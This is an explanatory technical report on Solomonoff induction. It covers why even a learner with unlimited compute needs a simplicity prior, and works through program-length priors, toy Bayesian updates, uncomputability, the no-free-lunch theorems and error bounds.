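# Solomonoff induction: why a learner with unlimited compute still needs a simplicity prior

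## The ideal predictor and what it is given

Solomonoff induction is an idealised method for predicting what comes next in a sequence of observations. The American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964. It considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. It adjusts the weights as observations arrive and predicts with the weighted average of all the hypotheses. No physical computer can carry it out, because it requires unlimited memory and computing time. People simplify constantly, for example by remembering the gist of a conversation and forgetting the words, and an obvious explanation is that brains are small and slow. Solomonoff induction lets us ask whether a learner without those limits would still have to simplify.

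The answer matters to people who hope to learn about the world by inspecting AI systems. Evan Hubinger's 2019 post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes a proposal by Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, to train a model only to predict and then inspect what it has learned, using it as a microscope on the world. On Hubinger's account, Olah expects the concepts inside models to grow crisper until roughly human-level performance and "quite alien" after that. A much larger machine may not need coarse concepts if people use them only because they lack memory and speed. But if a shortage of data forces any learner to simplify, some pressure to simplify remains however large the machine grows.

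### Programs as hypotheses

The observations form a string of bits, x, which grows one bit at a time. After each bit, the predictor must give a probability that the next one is a 1. Restricting the problem to bits loses little generality, because camera footage, text and tables of measurements all have binary encodings. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) held that all or almost all problems of induction take the form of extrapolating a long sequence of symbols.

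A hypothesis is a program that assigns probabilities to bit strings. The program "print 01 over and over" is deterministic, so it allows only one sequence. The fair-coin hypothesis gives each next bit a probability of one half, whatever came before, so it gives every string of n bits a probability of 2^−n.

To run arbitrary programs, the predictor needs a universal machine, a computer that can reproduce the behaviour of any other computer from its description. An ordinary laptop would qualify if its memory could grow on demand. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, describe the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, as having memory that is finite at any moment but can always be extended. Solomonoff induction uses a variant called the monotone machine, which reads its input and writes its output from left to right and never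 erases an output bit. Its output at any point is therefore the beginning of a history that may continue forever. There are infinitely many universal machines, and the same program can be longer on one than on another. Critics of the theory take this dependence on the choice of machine seriously.

Program length supplies the measure of simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the chosen universal machine U produce x:

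K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

Rathmanner and Hutter compare a string of one thousand 9s with a random thousand-digit number. A one-line loop prints the 9s, but the shortest program that prints the random number has to contain its digits. The phrase "a random thousand-digit number" is short, but it also fits vastly many others, so it doesn't identify this one. The definition extends from strings to hypotheses, where K is the length of the shortest program that computes the hypothesis's probabilities.

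Programs must be self-delimiting before their lengths can serve as weights. This means that a program's own bits mark where it ends, so no program is the beginning of another. If all 2^n bit strings of length n counted as programs with weight 2^−n, the weights at each length would add up to 1, and the total over all lengths would be infinite. For self-delimiting programs, the weights 2^−length add up to at most 1 (Kraft's inequality), as a prior probability requires. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* builds a self-delimiting code by putting the length in front. In a simplified version of that code, the five-bit program 10110 becomes 1110 101 10110. The three 1s mean that the length takes up three bits, the 0 ends the count, and 101 is five in binary. The overhead here is seven bits, but it grows only with the logarithm of the program's length, so a million-bit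 program needs just forty-one.

We can picture this prior by imagining that the universal machine reads bits from a fair coin. The chance that the input begins with a particular k-bit program is 2^−k, so a particular ten-bit program turns up about once in a thousand attempts and a particular twenty-bit program about once in a million.

### The mixture

Now let M(x) be the probability that the output begins with x when the input is coin flips. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, write it as a sum:

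M(x) = Σ 2^−length(p), over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x

"Minimal" means that p without its last bit would no longer print x. This condition keeps the sum from including the same program many times with useless bits added to the end.

Rathmanner and Hutter derive the same formula from a starting point with no preference for simplicity. They give each of the 2^ℓ inputs of some large length ℓ the same weight, 2^−ℓ. A k-bit program that prints x and ignores whatever follows it begins 2^(ℓ−k) of those inputs, which have a total weight of 2^−k. Shorter programs get more weight because more of the inputs begin with them. Whether this justifies favouring simple hypotheses is disputed.

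The predictor also has a form closer to everyday Bayesian statistics. Give each hypothesis ν a prior weight of 2^−K(ν), multiply by the probability ν(x) that it assigns to the observations, and add up:

ξ(x) = Σ 2^−K(ν) · ν(x)

The two sums agree up to a constant factor that does not depend on x. A sum over deterministic programs can represent hypotheses that involve chance because the programs' input can be random. For example, a four-bit program that copies the rest of its input to the output will produce coin flips if its input is coin flips. It contributes 2^−(4+n) to the sum for any n-bit string, which is the prior weight of a four-bit program times the fair-coin probability of the string.

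Prediction is then a matter of division. The probability that the next bit is a 1, after observations x, is

M(x1) / M(x)

where x1 stands for x with a 1 added at the end. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, is already inside this ratio. Every hypothesis begins with its prior weight. Each new bit multiplies that weight by the probability the hypothesis gave to the bit, and division by the total makes the weights sum to 1 again. A deterministic hypothesis keeps its whole weight as long as it is right and drops to zero at the first mistake. The fair coin can never be wrong outright, but it loses half its weight with every bit.

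Some programs print x and then nothing more, for instance because they enter a loop that writes no output. M(x0) and M(x1) therefore add up to less than M(x). Mathematicians call a function that loses probability in this way a semimeasure. Solomonoff corrects this by dividing M(x0) and M(x1) by their sum, which makes them add up to 1 and keeps their ratio the same.

Solomonoff's 1964 paper sets out four models of induction and gives heuristic arguments that three of them are equivalent. Solomonoff admitted in the abstract that "few rigorous results are presented". According to Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), one of the models was a plain mixture over all computable probability distributions. Leonid Levin, a student of Andrey Kolmogorov's, made the theory rigorous in work of 1970 and in a dissertation of January 1971, which appeared in English as *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic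 Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (2010). The rigorous version includes programs that stall, because a procedure can list all programs but cannot list only those that never stall. The mixture over this larger class is itself a member of the class.

### One update by hand

Suppose only four hypotheses exist, with the program lengths in the table below. The lengths are made up and would be greater on a real universal machine. The observed bits are 0, 1, 0, 1. The weights in the table are in units of 1/512 and are not normalized, so each column's total is M of the string at its head.

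| Hypothesis | Length | Prior | After 0 | After 01 | After 010 | After 0101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for ever | 3 bits | 64 | 64 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 4 bits | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 0 and 1 in alternation | 5 bits | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 0101, then 1 for ever | 9 bits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 113 | 97 | 25 | 21 | 19 |
| Chance that the next bit is 1 | | 14% | 26% | 16% | 90% | 11% |

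At first, the constant sequence has more than half of the total weight, but the second bit rules it out. The coin hypothesis loses half its weight with each bit. After four bits, the alternating sequence has 16/19 of the remaining weight, or about 84%.

The probability that the fifth bit is a 1 is M(01011)/M(0101). The alternation continues with a 0, so it contributes nothing to M(01011). The coin contributes half of its remaining 2 parts and the last hypothesis contributes its 1 part, for a total of 2. The probability is therefore 2/19, or about 11%. If the fifth bit is a 0, the last hypothesis is ruled out and the alternation rises to 16 parts in 17. If it is a 1, the alternation is ruled out despite having matched the first four bits, and the coin and the last hypothesis have equal shares.

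The alternation and the last hypothesis both assigned probability 1 to each of the four observed bits, so their weights are still in the ratio 16 to 1, as they were before the first bit. That ratio comes entirely from the prior, because their programs differ in length by four bits.

### Unlimited computing and its one remaining gap

The article *unbounded analysis* explains "unbounded" with an example from chess. In the first paper on computer chess, in 1950, Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every legal continuation to the end of the game. The search is finite because the rules on draws prevent endless games, so a large enough computer would complete it. This solution is unbounded because it ignores how much computation the search needs. It took another forty-seven years and several new ideas before the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry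 Kasparov within real limits of time and hardware.

Solomonoff induction requires more computation than Shannon's program because its calculation never ends. To approximate M(x), one runs all programs in parallel, starting with a few steps of the first, then a few of the first and second, then a few of the first three, and so on. Whenever a program finishes printing x, one adds its weight to a running total. The total climbs towards M(x) and never exceeds it. But one can never tell how much is missing, because a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may still print x, and no general method can determine whether it will.

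Predictions are harder to approximate than M itself, because each is a ratio of two growing totals, and such a ratio can rise or fall. In the toy example, suppose the totals so far give 2/19 for a 1. Then a slow five-bit program prints 01011. It adds 16 parts to both totals, and the estimate jumps to 18/35, or 51%. Much later another five-bit program may print 01010, and the estimate falls back to 18/51, or 35%. Leike and Hutter call quantities of this kind limit computable. An "anytime algorithm" for them can be stopped at any moment to give a provisional answer. The answer will be close to correct if the algorithm has run long enough, but nobody knows how long that is. Neth also observes in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) that the estimates eventually converge, but that a given step is not guaranteed to bring them closer.

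No program can compute the exact prediction M(x1)/M(x) for every x, by any method. The argument goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. Suppose such a program existed. A second program could use it to generate a sequence, writing 0 whenever the predicted probability of a 1 is above one half and writing 1 otherwise. Every bit of this sequence has a predicted probability of at most one half, so M gives the first t bits a probability of at most 2^−t. But the second program has some fixed length k and belongs to the sum that defines M, so it contributes 2^−k to that probability, however large t is. Once t is greater than k, the sum is smaller than one of its own terms, which is impossible.

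The same argument applies to every computable approximation of the ideal predictor. Sterkenburg points out that anyone who wants an actual prediction must eventually stop the approximation and use the current value. If a program decides when to stop, the approximation and the stopping rule together form a computable predictor, and there is a computable sequence that it will never learn to predict. Allowing more computing steps brings the predictor closer to the ideal in a clear sense, but with any finite budget it will still fail to learn some computable pattern, whereas the ideal eventually learns them all. The ideal is also hard to clean up, since Leike and Hutter show that removing the contributions of programs that stall can leave a predictor that is not even limit computable.

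Arbital's article *Hypercomputer* lists Solomonoff induction among the programs that only an imaginary machine could run, one that can tell whether any given program will ever halt. The unbounded learner in this report has such a machine. It has no limit on computing time or memory, and it has the exact value of M(x1)/M(x), as though every program had already run forever. If even this learner has to simplify, a shortage of computing cannot be the cause.

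### Memory, computing time and data

A learner can be short of memory, computing time or data. Memory limits how many observations, hypotheses and unfinished calculations it can store. Computing time limits how many steps it can take before it has to answer. Data are the observations it has received. Memory and time are partly linked, because a machine cannot fill more memory than it has time to write to, but data are independent of both.

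Suppose a learner must predict the moves of a flawless chess player. With very little memory, it cannot store the record of past games. With ample memory but little time, it can store the rules of chess and Shannon's search program, but it will never finish a search. With unlimited memory and time, it can work out which moves are flawless in any position. Often there are several, and the player chooses among them by habit. The learner can infer that habit only from the games already played, and more computation will not give it more games to learn from.

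Program length is distinct from these limits. As a comment on Arbital's *Solomonoff induction* stresses, it is the space needed to state a program to the universal machine, not the memory the program uses while it runs. It also has little to do with running time. Shannon's perfect chess player is a short program that would take an absurdly long time to run. A table of the right move for every position would answer at once, but it would be too long for any physical memory to hold. The prior of Solomonoff induction favours the short program, however long it takes to run. Since this preference is not a way of saving resources, a learner with unlimited resources can have it too.

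The unbounded learner still lacks data. The sequence of observations may continue without end, but at every moment the learner has received only a finite number of bits, n, and infinitely many programs print those n bits and then continue differently. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* quotes Sextus Empiricus, who objected in the second century that a rule drawn from some cases may fail in one of the cases left out, and that nobody can go through them all. Unlimited compute does not answer this objection. The learner can run every program that fits and find out exactly what each implies about bit n + 1, but it still has only the first n bits with which to choose among them. In the toy example, every calculation is complete and exact, and the chance that the fifth bit is a 1 is still 2 in 19.

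## Why equal weights for all hypotheses prevent learning

Infinitely many programs fit the first n bits and disagree about the next one. A learner with no reason to prefer any continuation might give every possible sequence the same weight, which sounds like the modest choice. There are 2^n strings of n bits, so each gets a probability of 2^−n. Now suppose the learner has seen a string x of length n. The strings x0 and x1 each have probability 2^−(n+1), so the chance that the next bit is a 1 is

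2^−(n+1) / 2^−n = 1/2

A learner that gives every binary sequence equal weight makes the same prediction whatever string x it has observed. Bayes' rule removes every sequence that disagrees with x, but half of the remaining sequences continue with a 0 and half with a 1, so even after a million alternating bits the learner gives even odds on the next one. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives an everyday example. If people had classified the sky as blue for a thousand years, a uniform prior over its possible colours through time would still make green as likely as blue tomorrow.

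The uniform prior is a strong assumption about the data. It gives every n-bit string a probability of 2^−n, just as the fair-coin hypothesis does, so a learner who adopts it is certain from the start that the observations are fair coin flips. The learner gives a probability of more than 99.8% to finding between 450 and 550 ones in the first thousand bits. If all thousand are ones, the learner has no other hypothesis to adopt. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, argue that the uniform distribution can be seen as an explicit assumption that learning is impossible.

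### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems extend this result from one learner to all learners. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published the first versions in the 1990s. Roughly, they showed that if every possible problem gets equal weight, every learning algorithm has the same average error on cases it has not seen.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate this with a person who eats oatmeal on three mornings and tries to predict each morning whether it will be tasty. There are eight possible histories. An algorithm has to make a prediction for each of the seven records the person might have on waking (no mornings yet, one tasty morning, one bad morning, and so on), so there are 2^7 = 128 possible algorithms. Each algorithm is right every morning in one history, wrong once in three histories, wrong twice in three others and wrong every morning in the last. Averaged over the eight histories,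 it is wrong exactly half the time. "Expect today to be like yesterday" and "expect today to be unlike yesterday" have the same list of scores and differ only in which history gives which score.

Larger problems work the same way. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) considers rules that give a yes or no answer for each seven-bit input. There are 128 inputs, so there are 2^128 rules, or about 3 × 10^38. If a learner sees the right answers for 100 inputs, 2^28 rules still fit, and exactly half of those rules answer yes for each of the other 28 inputs.

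Wolpert concluded that "all learning algorithms are equivalent" on average. Cross-validation, a standard method, chooses among algorithms by testing each on data held back from training. By Wolpert's reasoning, it is no more justified than anti-cross-validation, which picks the algorithm with the worst test result. Wolpert's *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) describes two scientists with the same set of favourite algorithms. Each scientist is in effect a learning algorithm too, so the theorems give no a priori reason to prefer one scientist's hypothesis to the other's.

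This conclusion depends on the equal weighting, which is strange because it gives almost all the weight to problems in which there is nothing to learn. Fewer than 2^(n−k+1) programs have at most n − k bits, so at most a fraction 2^(1−k) of all n-bit strings have a program that is k or more bits shorter than the string. For k = 11, that is less than one string in a thousand. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) derives a no-free-lunch theorem from this count. If a large dataset has uniformly random labels, then with high probability no classifier of limited size can match even those labels appreciably better than guessing.

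Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels in real datasets. For two standard image collections and most of the tables they tried, the compressed labels were far shorter than random labels would allow, so they could reject the hypothesis of uniformly random labels with extremely high confidence. But this evidence comes from data already collected, and a sceptic can ask why the next dataset should be compressible too. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that a similar assumption, that a rule which fits a large sample will also fit new cases, has been criticised as circular, because it takes induction to conclude from induction's past success that it will keep working.

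Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw a narrower lesson from the theorems: any procedure whose only input is data must have a bias. Many standard methods also take in a model, which is a list of hypotheses, and their bias lies in that list. Equal weights do no harm if the list is short enough. Suppose a learner considers only four sequences: all 0s, all 1s, and the two alternations. With equal weights, the chance that the first bit is a 1 is one half, and after two bits only one sequence fits the data. This learner succeeds because its list leaves out almost every sequence. Solomonoff induction includes every computable hypothesis, so its bias must come from the weights.

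Unequal weights are not always enough. Lattimore and Hutter note that some non-uniform distributions have symmetries that also make every algorithm perform equally. Solomonoff's prior lacks those symmetries, and they prove that some algorithm beats guessing under it. The rule that labels everything 1 has a fixed share of the prior, however many cases there are, so an algorithm that answers 1 after seeing only 1s gains a little on average. Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak", and they show how a poor choice of data can undo a preference for simplicity. If each of the sixteen four-bit strings from 0000 to 1111 is labeled with its first bit, a learner that sees labels only for the first eight sees eight 0s. The simplest rule that fits is probably "always 0", which is wrong about the other eight. If coin flips had decided which labels to reveal, the learner would very likely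 have found the right rule.

### Programs that fit perfectly

In the previous section's toy example, the alternation and its rival with an exception kept their prior ratio of 16 to 1. The same holds for any two deterministic programs that printed the observed bits. Both assigned those bits a probability, or likelihood, of 1, so only the prior makes one more probable than the other as long as both match the observations.

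Suppose the learner has seen 40 alternating bits, beginning with 0. The table compares three programs that fit these bits. Their lengths are again made up, and the alternating program is longer than in the earlier toy example.

| Program | Length | Next bit | Weight relative to the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law: 0 and 1 in alternation for ever | 15 bits | 0 | 1 |
| Alternation for 40 bits, then 1 for ever | 30 bits | 1 | 2^−15, or 1 in 32,768 |
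| The 40 bits stored verbatim, then 1 for ever | 55 bits | 1 | 2^−40, or 1 in 1.1 trillion |

The lengths follow from what each program contains. In the self-delimiting code of the previous section, the number 40 is 1110 110 101000, which takes 13 bits. Another two bits specify what comes afterwards. The second program therefore consists of the 15-bit law plus these 15 bits. The third has the same 15 bits, plus a 40-bit copy of the data instead of the law.

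The chance that the next bit is a 1 would be two thirds if the three programs had equal weights, but it is about 0.003% with weights of 2^−length.

A program can store the 40 bits and then continue in any way, so there are infinitely many memorising hypotheses, but their combined weight is small. All these programs begin with the same 53 bits, 13 for the number and 40 for the data. The possible endings are self-delimiting programs, so their weights add up to at most 1. The whole family therefore has a weight of at most 2^−53, which is 2^38, or about 275 billion, times less than the weight of the law.

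Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, applies the same reasoning to theories that people devise after the evidence is in. Astronomers knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit well before Einstein's general relativity explained it, and it is unclear how a Bayesian should treat a theory proposed after the evidence it explains. In Solomonoff induction, every hypothesis has its weight of 2^−K from the beginning, regardless of when somebody thinks of it. If a theory fits only because its author built the observations into it, its program contains those observations, which makes the program longer and the theory's weight lower.

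Memorising is a better strategy when the data have no pattern. The shortest program for 40 coin flips usually has to contain the flips. Its main competitor is the four-bit program from the previous section that copies random input to the output, which has a weight of 2^−44 after 40 flips. The programs that memorise the flips have a combined weight of at most 2^−53, or 1/512 of that. Each new flip halves the copying program's weight, but it also adds a bit to every memorising program, so the gap widens only slowly. A commenter on *More and Less than Solomonoff Induction*, a post about adapting the theory to limited resources, calls this competition between short random hypotheses and long programs that contain the random bits "inconvenient". It does limited damage to the predictions because the copying program keeps its lead.

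### Laws with an exception

In the table, the second and third programs print the same infinite sequence. The version with the stored bits is 25 bits longer, so it adds only one part in 33 million to the sequence's existing weight. When data follow a simple law, storing them verbatim takes more bits than writing "the law holds up to here". The programs that compete with the law are therefore those that state it and add an exception.

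Programs that follow the law and then break it also stay short as the data accumulate. After 1,000 alternating bits, a memorising program has to store all 1,000 bits. A program that breaks the law at that point has to store only the number 1,000, which takes 19 bits in the same code, and the ending, which takes two. Its total length is 36 bits, and its weight is about one two-millionth of the law's. After a million bits, such a program needs at most 48 bits, while the memorising program needs more than a million.

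Observations can never eliminate all such hypotheses. If bit 41 continues the alternation, it rules out every program that breaks the law at bit 41, but infinitely many programs that first break it later, such as at bit 42 or bit 5,000, still fit the data. The learner's confidence in the law therefore depends on how much weight the prior gives to programs that break it.

Hutter worked out how much doubt remains. If the learner has seen n ones and nothing else, the probability that the next bit is a 0 is

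M(0 | 1^n) ≈ 2^−K(n)

where 1^n stands for n ones in a row, K(n) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the number n, and the two sides agree up to a constant factor. A program that prints n ones and then a 0 needs little more than a description of n, so it has a weight of at least about 2^−K(n). In the other direction, anyone who has such a program can run it and count the ones, so the program is itself a description of n. This is why all such programs together cannot have much more weight than that. For laws other than "all ones", Hutter's lower bound is the same, but the upper bound grows with the complexity of the law. The result is therefore informative only when the law is simple.

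For most numbers n, K(n) is close to the number of binary digits in n, so the doubt is 1/n or somewhat less. Pierre-Simon Laplace got a similar figure by assuming that all possible chances of a sunrise were equally likely in advance, which makes the probability of an exception after n sunrises 1/(n + 2). He counted 5,000 years of sunrises, or 1,826,213 days, and put the chance that the sun would fail to rise the next day at 1 in 1,826,215. Laplace's doubts add up to an infinite total over all future days, whereas those of Solomonoff induction have a finite total, which is related to its bounds on total error.

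Some numbers have much shorter descriptions than their neighbours, and the predicted probability of an exception rises at those points. Rathmanner and Hutter compare 1,000,000 with 982,093. The predictor gives a higher probability to a 0 after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, although both probabilities are tiny. Hutter admits that such "magic numbers" look odd, but finds them "not completely absurd". Programmers did expect trouble on 1 January 2000, for example, and the number of cells in an early embryo follows the powers of two. In practice, a learner often does not know how many observations came before it started counting, and averaging over the possibilities smooths out the peaks. The peaks occur because the prior gives an exception more weight when its position takes less information to specify.

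### Infinitely many weights must shrink

A more basic problem with equal weights is that no uniform prior over all programs exists. A prior's weights must sum to one, but there are infinitely many programs. If they all had the same positive weight, however small, the total would be infinite, and if they all had zero weight, the total would be zero.

Because the weights add up to at most 1, they must also approach zero as programs grow longer. At most 1,000 programs can have a weight of 0.001 or more, and at most a million can have a weight of 0.000001 or more. Only finitely many programs can reach any given positive threshold, and every program longer than the longest of these falls below it. Anyone who assigns a probability to each of infinitely many programs therefore has some bias against long ones, whether or not they accept Occam's razor, the traditional advice to prefer simpler explanations.

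*More and Less than Solomonoff Induction* offers this as the beginning of a Bayesian case for the prior. The post adds that weights that fall exponentially with program length are the maximum-entropy choice, meaning the most evenly spread distribution that meets the constraints. This is true if the constraint is a given average program length, but someone has to choose that average, and the choice determines how fast the weights fall. The post itself says this "is not a complete answer".

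The rate of decline is therefore still a choice. Weights of 4^−k for k-bit programs add up to less than 1, just as weights of 2^−k do. In the 40-bit example, they would raise the odds against the exception from 2^15 to 2^30, or about a billion to one. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* mentions that any decreasing function of K might express the preference, subject to the axioms of probability. With a decline this steep, however, a true hypothesis that is 15 bits longer than a false one needs evidence favoring it by a factor of more than 2^30, instead of 2^15, to become the more probable of the two.

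The argument also doesn't determine how a prior ranks any finite set of programs. A prior could put 99% of its weight on a single memorising program of a million bits and divide the remaining 1% among all other programs according to length. Another could rank all programs shorter than a million bits from longest to shortest. In both cases the weights still approach zero as programs get longer. Both priors would qualify under Sterkenburg's definition of a Bayesian mixture, which only requires the weights to be positive and add up to no more than 1. The three programs in the table are also a finite set, so normalisation is no reason to rank the law above the memorising program. It guarantees a bias against sufficiently long programs but doesn't determine how long they must be.

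### Counting random programs

The counting argument shows that shorter programs get more weight, and how much more. In Rathmanner and Hutter's version, introduced in the previous section, all inputs of some large length L get equal weight. Let L be 100. The 15-bit law occupies the first 15 bits of an input, and the machine ignores the other 85, so 2^85 of the 2^100 inputs run the law. The 30-bit program with the exception accounts for 2^70 inputs, and the 55-bit memorising program for 2^45. All of these inputs print the 40 observed bits and survive the update, so inputs that run the law still outnumber those that run the program with the exception by 2^15 to 1. A k-bit program's share of the inputs is 2^−k, as before, for any L of at least k.

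A uniform prior allows learning when it is placed on the inputs to a universal machine. Hutter points out that the no-free-lunch theorems also use a uniform distribution, and that passing it through a universal machine "defeats these negative implications". If the machine merely copied its input to its output, each 100-bit input would print only itself. Equal weights on inputs would then be equal weights on outputs, and the next bit would always be equally likely to be 0 or 1. On a universal machine, 2^85 different 100-bit inputs print the alternating sequence, whereas there may be none that print a given 100-bit string without any pattern.

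*A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* describes this as a change in what we assume is random. In the sceptic's world, history is chosen at random, so nobody could predict it. The post instead considers a world where a randomly chosen program generates the history. It starts from what it calls the minimal assumption that our world is computed, and it treats the program as uniformly random because we don't know which one it is.

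The argument is weakest where it moves from ignorance to equal weights, because the result depends on what is weighted equally. Hutter discusses the same difficulty for a coin with an unknown chance θ of landing heads. Spreading belief evenly over θ gives a probability of 1/4 that θ is below 1/4, while spreading it evenly over the square root of θ gives a probability of 1/2. Both choices could be called neutral. Similarly, a person can be neutral about histories or about programs, but only neutrality about programs leads to learning. The counting argument shows that a preference for short programs follows from treating all inputs to a universal machine alike, but a sceptic who would rather treat all histories alike has no reason to accept that starting point. Sterkenburg also questions whether the preference for simplicity is what makes the predictor succeed.

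The argument favours hypotheses that random input is likely to produce. A short program makes a hypothesis likely in this sense, but *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* notes that a hypothesis can also gain weight from having very many longer programs. For example, if 1,024 different 40-bit programs produce the same predictions, their combined weight is 2^−30, the same as that of a single 30-bit program.

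### What Bayes' rule supplies by itself

The learner may not need a simplicity prior, because Bayes' rule already penalises needlessly flexible hypotheses. Suppose a coin lands heads 50 times in 100 flips, and two hypotheses have equal prior weights. One is that the coin is fair. The other is that it has some unknown bias, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely in advance.

The fair-coin hypothesis gives any particular sequence of 100 flips a probability of 2^−100. For a coin of unknown bias, Hutter gives the standard formula for the probability of a sequence with h heads and t tails, h! t! / (h + t + 1)!, which is 50! 50! / 101! for 50 heads and 50 tails. Such a sequence favours the fair coin by about 8 to 1.

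If a coin's bias is unknown and has a flat prior, every number of heads from 0 to 100 is equally likely in 100 flips, so exactly 50 has a probability of 1/101, or about 1%. A fair coin gives exactly 50 heads with a probability of about 8%. The unknown-bias hypothesis can fit any result, but it spreads its probability so widely that each result gets only a little. 70 heads would favor it by more than 400 to 1, because a fair coin almost never gives that result. The penalty for flexibility comes entirely from the likelihoods and doesn't require anyone to decide that a fair coin is simpler.

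This help disappears when the programs being compared are deterministic. In the 40-bit example, the law and the program with the exception each put all their probability on a single sequence. Both sequences have matched the observed bits, so both programs gave those bits a probability of 1. The memorising program looks contrived, but its likelihood is also 1 for the same reason.

Treating all the exceptions as one flexible hypothesis barely restores the penalty. Suppose this hypothesis is that the alternation breaks at some bit between 1 and 1,000, with every position equally likely. After 40 unbroken bits, 960 of the 1,000 positions are still possible, so the hypothesis has a likelihood of 96%, almost as high as the law's. The penalty is small because most versions of the hypothesis still fit the data perfectly. The unknown bias suffered a larger penalty because most values of the bias fitted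 the flips badly.

The grouping also favors the law over each individual exception before any data arrive. If the law and the flexible hypothesis each start with half the weight, each exception starts with 1/2,000, a thousandth of the law's weight. This preference comes from the prior, not from Bayes' rule.

We can rewrite the coin example in the same way because, as Rathmanner and Hutter explain, a hypothesis involving chance is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones. For 100 flips, the fair-coin hypothesis is an even mixture of all 2^100 sequences. The unknown-bias hypothesis mixes the same sequences but gives more weight to those that are mostly heads or mostly tails. A particular sequence with 50 heads gets eight times as much weight in the first mixture as in the second. The deterministic hypothesis that predicts this sequence gives it probability 1 in both mixtures, so the factor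 of eight comes from the prior weights.

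## How much an unbounded learner can infer from finite data

The prior weight of a hypothesis also limits how much the learner can lose by not knowing in advance that this hypothesis predicts best. The mixture ξ(x) is a sum with one term for each hypothesis, and no term is negative. The sum is therefore at least as large as the term for hypothesis i, which is its weight w_i times the probability ν_i(x) that it gives to the observations:

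ξ(x) ≥ w_i · ν_i(x)

The name for this property is dominance, and it holds for every string x and every hypothesis in the mixture.

Log loss turns dominance into a statement about predictions. The log loss of a prediction is −log2 of the probability it gave to the bit that actually came. That is zero for certainty, one bit for even odds and two bits for a probability of 1/4. The probabilities of successive bits multiply, so their losses add up, and the total loss on a string x is −log2 of the probability of x. In logarithms, the inequality becomes

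−log2 ξ(x) ≤ −log2 ν_i(x) + log2(1/w_i)

The regret is the mixture's total loss minus that of hypothesis i. It is at most log2(1/w_i), which is K bits if w_i is 2^−K. Sterkenburg points out that this limit is the same for every outcome sequence, regardless of its length or what produced it.

In the toy example with four hypotheses, the mixture gave the bits 0, 1, 0, 1 probabilities of 86%, 26%, 84% and 90%, for a total loss of 2.6 bits. About three quarters of this loss came from the second bit, which ruled out the constant sequence. The alternating hypothesis has zero loss, so the regret against it is 2.6 bits, well below the 5-bit bound set by its program length.

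### A law of 1,000 bits

Suppose the data follow a deterministic law whose shortest program has 1,000 bits. The law gives every observed bit a probability of 1, so its loss is zero and the mixture's total loss is at most 1,000 bits. If the learner always guesses the bit it considers more probable, then whenever it guesses wrong, it had given the actual bit a probability of at most one half, which adds at least one bit to its loss. The learner can therefore make at most 1,000 wrong guesses, even if the sequence never ends.

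Solomonoff proved a more general theorem in 1978, which also covers processes that involve chance. Let μ be the true process, let x_<t be the observations before step t, and let E stand for the average over the sequences that μ can produce. For every computable μ,

Σ E[(ξ(1 | x_<t) − μ(1 | x_<t))²] ≤ (ln 2)/2 · K(μ)

where the sum runs over all steps t. In words, the learner's predicted probability and the true one may differ, but the squares of all the differences have a finite expected total, in proportion to the complexity of the process. Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* (2003), gives a version for any finite set of symbols. It adds up the errors for every symbol, so with two symbols it counts each error twice and the bound is twice as large.

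The proof starts from the regret bound. On average, the mixture loses at most K bits more than the true process, or K ln 2 in natural-log units. This expected regret is the sum, over all steps, of the expected relative entropy between the true probability p and the predicted probability q, which measures the average extra loss from predicting with q when p is correct. Relative entropy is always at least 2(p − q)². Twice the total expected squared error is therefore at most K ln 2, which is the theorem.

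For the 1,000-bit law, the limit on the squared error is about 347. Every wrong guess has a squared error of at least a quarter, so this limit allows up to 1,386 wrong guesses, while the direct count gives a tighter limit of 1,000. The theorem is more useful for processes that involve chance. For such a process with a complexity of 1,000 bits, the predicted probability will be off by more than 0.1 at no more than about 34,700 steps on average.

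A learner may keep guessing wrong even when its probabilities are right. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, someone who knows this will still be wrong about 30% of the flips. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* (2001) shows that the number of extra errors the learner makes, compared with a predictor that knows the true probabilities, grows only with the square root of that predictor's errors. If the predictor makes a hundred times as many errors, the limit on the learner's extra errors is only about ten times as high.

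### No date for the last mistake

None of these results gives a time by which the mistakes will end. A 1,000-bit law might print 1s for 10^100 steps and then repeat an irregular block of 900 bits forever, because a number like 10^100 takes few bits to specify. The learner would soon expect only 1s and would be right for longer than any physical process has lasted. It would then make hundreds of mistakes in the first irregular block. Hutter writes that the total bounds give "no guarantee on the next instance". Because the learner doesn't know the complexity of the true law, it also can't tell after 400 mistakes whether it has 600 left or none.

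But the mistakes do end. As the bits of the true sequence arrive, the probability that the mixture gives to the string so far can only fall, but it never falls below 2^−1,000, so it must level off at some positive value. Once it is close to that value, all the remaining bits together can hardly reduce it, so the learner gives a probability close to 1 to the entire future of the sequence.

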